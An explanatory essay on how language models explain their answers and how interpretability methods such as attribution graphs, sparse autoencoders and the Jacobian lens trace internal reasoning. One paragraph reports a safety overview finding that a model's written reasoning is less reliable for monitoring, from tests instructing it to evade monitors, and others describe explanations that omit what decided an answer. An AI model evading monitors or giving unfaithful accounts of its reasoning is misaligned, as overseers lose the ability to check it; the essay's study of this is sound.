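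Written reasoning can also lead a reader to the model's answer without being correct. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave models chains of thought written by other models, with any explicit statement of the answer removed. On medical calculations, this raised agreement between models from 25% to as much as 66%, often on a wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing predictions on a changed question. Even so, accurate predictions cannot establish which of several equivalent computations a model used. For example, the explanation "It multiplies the number by itself" would perfectly predict the output of the program that squares a number by adding odd numbers.

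### How both findings can hold

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argued in *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026) that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuited to self-explanations because the assumptions Jacovi and Goldberg identified do not hold for language models. A model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Removing a comma can change its answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar. If an experimenter deletes the words an explanation names, the model may rely on what it learned in training or refuse to answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the model's decision.

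These objections are strong against judging an explanation from one edit and one run, but weaker against tests that repeat the runs and use realistic inputs. Mayne and colleagues took their changed questions from real records in most of their tasks and measured how much the answers of two of the models varied. Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude prediction tests in a footnote because they consider these rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. They also state that models have no access to the processes behind their outputs. The small advantage of models' own explanations is some evidence against this, although for reasoning models it may come from access to their own chain of thought.

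The hint experiments cover only cases where one known factor changed the answer, and they measure whether the model mentioned it. The prediction study instead measures any useful information that explanations convey about ordinary cases, averaged over thousands of them.

A model's explanation of its own answer can do well on one test and fail the other, because it can be informative about the model's usual behaviour and still leave out the document that decided a particular answer. Suppose a prompt about a patient includes a note that a professor suspects heart disease. The model agrees, and its explanation cites the patient's age and cholesterol. This may help someone predict its decisions about younger patients, even if the note decided this answer. But in that case, anyone who relied on the explanation would wrongly expect the same decision with the note removed.

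OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is less reliable for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This finding is based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. The overview also states that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond reading the model's reasoning.

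## Explanations read from inside the model

A link from the Moon answer to passage A doesn't show the steps between the prompt and the answer. If researchers could identify the main steps, they might learn whether the model copied "3,475" from A, recalled it, or doubled the radius. Activation patching, which van Dort and Heuss used to study citations, shows where in the network a step happens. The methods in this section also try to determine what the step represents.

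### Features and dictionary learning

For each token, a language model keeps a list of thousands of numbers, which every layer uses and updates. Individual numbers and neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

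Suppose a tiny model has only two internal numbers but must represent three concepts:

| Concept | Internal numbers |
|---|---|
| Moon | (1, 0) |
| Diameter | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Football | (−0.5, −0.87) |

The first number is −0.5 for both "diameter" and "football", so it can't distinguish them, but the pair of numbers can. A pattern like this across many numbers is called a feature.

Dictionary learning is a way to find features when nobody knows them in advance. A program records a model's internal numbers on a large amount of text and describes each list *x* as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

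$$x \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here *d*ᵢ is a feature and *a*ᵢ, which is never negative, is how active it is. Training adjusts both to make this quantity small:

$$\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_i a_i d_i \Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate descriptions, and the second penalises descriptions that use many features. In the tiny model, (−0.5, 0.87) can be described as one unit of "diameter", or as two units of "diameter" plus one each of "Moon" and "football", because the three patterns add up to zero. The longer description has four times the penalty, so training favours the one-unit description.

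A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained this way to rebuild the numbers it receives. A transcoder uses features to predict a layer's output from its input. It can therefore replace the layer's calculation, which lets researchers trace how one feature activates another.

### Building an attribution graph

Anthropic researchers used transcoders to map the steps behind individual answers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One of their prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They build the graph, called an attribution graph, in six steps:

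1. They train a substitute model. A transcoder with 30 million features replaces the layers that process information at each token. The attention layers, which move information between tokens, stay as they are.
2. They fit the substitute to this prompt. At each layer, they add an error term that makes up the difference between the substitute and the original. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, at their values from the original run. The substitute then gives exactly the original output.
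3. They draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. Arrows show how strongly each node affects later ones.
4. They prune the nodes and arrows that have little effect on the answer.
5. They read texts that activate each remaining feature, label the features, and group those with similar roles.
6. They change some of the features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

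The strength of an arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is how active *s* is and *w* is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If "Texas" has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to "say Austin", it contributes 1.2. If the total input is 2, that is 60% of it.

In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". The "Texas" features combine with features for "capital" to activate "say Austin" features. Weakening the "Dallas" features in the original model also weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

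The experiment left "Dallas" in the prompt and changed only the model's internal representation of the state. The model then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it used an intermediate step. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt should produce the same answer, but it would not show this, because a model that had memorised a separate sentence for each city would also answer "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model did not rely on the intermediate step alone.

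The result also suggests that the model could have answered after learning from one training document that Dallas is in Texas and from another that Austin is the state's capital. The graph can't show which documents those were.

### Deciding whether to answer from memory

Lindsey and colleagues also examine when a model answers from memory. Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

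In the graphs, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever the model responds to a user. Features for well-known people and familiar questions suppress this group. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

The same mechanism may explain some invented references. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. A list of documents would have explained this error less well, because the question was why the model answered at all.

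However, the explanation is incomplete. The researchers needed very strong interventions to get these effects, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model did.

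The transcoder loses some information when it replaces the original layers. In Haiku, the largest transcoder had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also ran substitutes for a smaller research model without error terms. The best one predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because they chose prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

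Pruning loses more. Ameisen and colleagues measure how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts of the graph that a researcher can see, and call this completeness. For one prompt about an acronym, they pruned the graph to four different sizes:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to read than one with 236, but omits far more of the calculation.

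For source attribution, the method's most serious gap is that it doesn't explain attention. It holds the attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out how the model found that word, which was by looking for what came after "Aunt".

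Copying the Moon's diameter from a passage is a similar task. Since the prompt's tokens are nodes, a graph could trace the answer to the figure in A or B, which would be a kind of source link. The graph would probably not show how the model found the figure or why it used A rather than B.

The graph is also a local explanation, because its error terms and attention patterns come from a single run. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an approximation of a function near one point, which becomes less accurate farther from that point. A graph for the Dallas prompt may therefore be wrong for a reworded version of that prompt.

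### Three objections

The substitute might reach the same answer as the original model by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph had a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen. Their usual transcoder, whose features can affect many later layers directly, reduced the chain to features in the first layer. If the original model builds up the signal gradually, the simpler graph is easier to read but less faithful to the model.

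The researchers respond by testing the graphs on the original model. Across pairs of features, the predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. In the case studies, they usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the range of layers with the largest effect. These tests can confirm the broad outline of a graph, such as the step through Texas, but not each arrow.

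Several circuits can also fit the same behaviour, a problem that Méloux and colleagues raised in 2025. Suppose three components each add 1 to a score, and the model answers "Austin" when the score reaches 2. Any two of them are enough, so three different circuits reproduce the answer equally well. Removing one component doesn't help choose between the circuits, because the other two still produce the answer. Removing components in pairs would reveal the full rule, but a real network has far too many combinations to test. A published circuit is therefore often better read as one that is sufficient for the behaviour than as the only one.

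Finally, people choose the labels, and a label can be wrong even when the feature is real. The clearest evidence comes from addition. For "36+59", Haiku's graph has one path that works out the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum, and together they give 95. After reading ordinary texts that activated one feature, the researchers thought it represented sums ending in 5. When they tested it on a full grid of two-digit problems, they found that it detected a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9.

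Researchers can test a label by predicting when the feature will be active on new text. This is easy for addition, where they could try all 10,000 problems, but much harder for a label such as "harmful request", which has no complete list of cases. However, Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the results.

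Outsiders can check some of this work on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of software that builds attribution graphs for models with public weights. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have since replicated and extended the method.

### From single graphs to the whole model

A dictionary of 30 million features is a global inventory of what a model can represent, but its entries may not match the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all twelve, because each "say 'during'" feature covered only some contexts. Larger dictionaries tended to divide concepts more finely.

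An inventory also says nothing about how features work together. In principle, researchers can read this from the weights without running any prompt, by calculating how strongly the output of each feature matches the input of another. Many of these connections have no effect in practice because the two features are never active together. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each connection *V* by a measure of how often the features occur together:

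$$V_{s \to t} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

where 𝔼 is an average over many texts. A connection between features that never occur together becomes zero.

This filter removed many meaningless connections in the examples the researchers studied. When they looked only at features active on addition problems, most of the remaining connections made sense. Elsewhere, they found the global connections mostly hard to understand. The filter also hides cases where one feature reliably switches another off, because the two are rarely active together. The "known answer" features seem to switch off the "can't answer" features in this way, so a global map made with this filter could miss part of what determines whether a model answers from memory.

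### Words the model is ready to say

A more recent method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state makes a model more likely to produce, now or later, without needing a trained dictionary of features. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

If *h*_ℓ,ₜ is the list of internal numbers at layer ℓ for token *t*, the method measures how a small change to it would affect the final layer at that token and all later ones. It averages the result over positions in a thousand prompts:

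$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an internal state by *J*_ℓ gives an estimate of the final state, which the model's normal output step turns into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Averaging is meant to separate what a state generally disposes the model to say from the state's effect in one particular prompt. This averaging makes *J*_ℓ global, but reading the words for one prompt gives a local explanation.

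For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

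The "spider" pattern might already contain some of the answer "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. Swapping the concept took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer.

The patterns for words account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal numbers, but they seem to matter a lot for this kind of reasoning. On 90 two-step questions, the researchers represented the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split that representation into the part the lens could describe and the rest. Swapping the part it could describe changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed it as expected in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the change from reaching the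 part the lens describes.

However, the lens can show a word that the model isn't using for the task. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model was naming an author who wrote in that language or just continuing the passage. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" inside the model changed the author it named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Finding "3,475" inside a model also wouldn't show that the model used it.

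The method may also reveal little about answers copied from documents. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active word patterns at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. Performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero, and performance on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce facts, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. But the model did about as well as before on SQuAD, which asks it to find answers in a supplied passage. If it finds the Moon's diameter in passage A the same way, the lens would miss most of that process. The exception for words about to be produced may have protected some copied answers, but it also applied to TriviaQA.

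The lens is also limited to concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues compare the patterns it finds to a "global workspace", a neuroscientific account of how information becomes available for reasoning and speech, but the swap experiments don't depend on that comparison.

### A model built to be interpreted

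All these methods try to interpret a model that has already been trained. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead trained Steerling-8B to use labelled concepts when it produces text. Their program sorted tags from millions of documents into more than 33,000 concepts, then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with those concepts.

Steerling passes its internal state through a layer of these concepts just before the output. Because this layer adds the concepts together, the raw score of an output token *y* splits exactly into separate contributions. In simplified form,

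$$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k\,(e_k \cdot W_y) + r \cdot W_y$$

where *c*ₖ is how active concept *k* is, *e*ₖ is its pattern, *W*_y is the set of output weights for the token, and *r* is everything the labelled concepts don't cover. If "astronomy" contributes 1.5, "measurement" 2 and the remainder 0.5, the token's score is 4. Nobody has to train a substitute or estimate these contributions, because the model itself adds them up to produce the score.

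The split is exact only for this last step. It doesn't show how the earlier layers made "astronomy" active, and the remainder *r* can contain anything. The labels come from a program, so they may not mean what a reader thinks they mean. A list of 33,000 concepts is also too short to include one for every fact, so the contributions might show that the Moon answer depends on "astronomy" and "measurement" without showing why the figure is 3,475.

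Deleting a passage can leave a prompt unlike anything in the model's training data. Steerling also addresses this problem, because it was trained to fill in masked tokens. Researchers can mask a passage instead of deleting it, which marks the information as missing in a form the model was trained to handle.

This design modestly reduced the model's performance. The added layer makes up 4% of the model's weights. Madsen and colleagues, who developed Steerling, report that the 8-billion-weight model scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

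Steerling also links its output to training documents. Its concept scores are part of the calculation that produces the answer, but the links come from a search for similar training data. That search doesn't measure how much a document affected the weights, and even developers who control the whole design can't read that effect from the finished model.

Dictionary features also don't show which documents created them. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. These texts help show what the feature detects, but they may come from public collections that the model never trained on.

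Influence functions could connect the two. The formula for a document's effect on an answer also works for other quantities that vary smoothly with the weights, including the total input to a feature. In the Dallas example, researchers could look for training documents that strengthened the input to "Texas" when the model reads "Dallas", and separately for those that strengthened the step from "Texas" to "Austin". They would still have to check the results by retraining the model without those documents, which might change the features.
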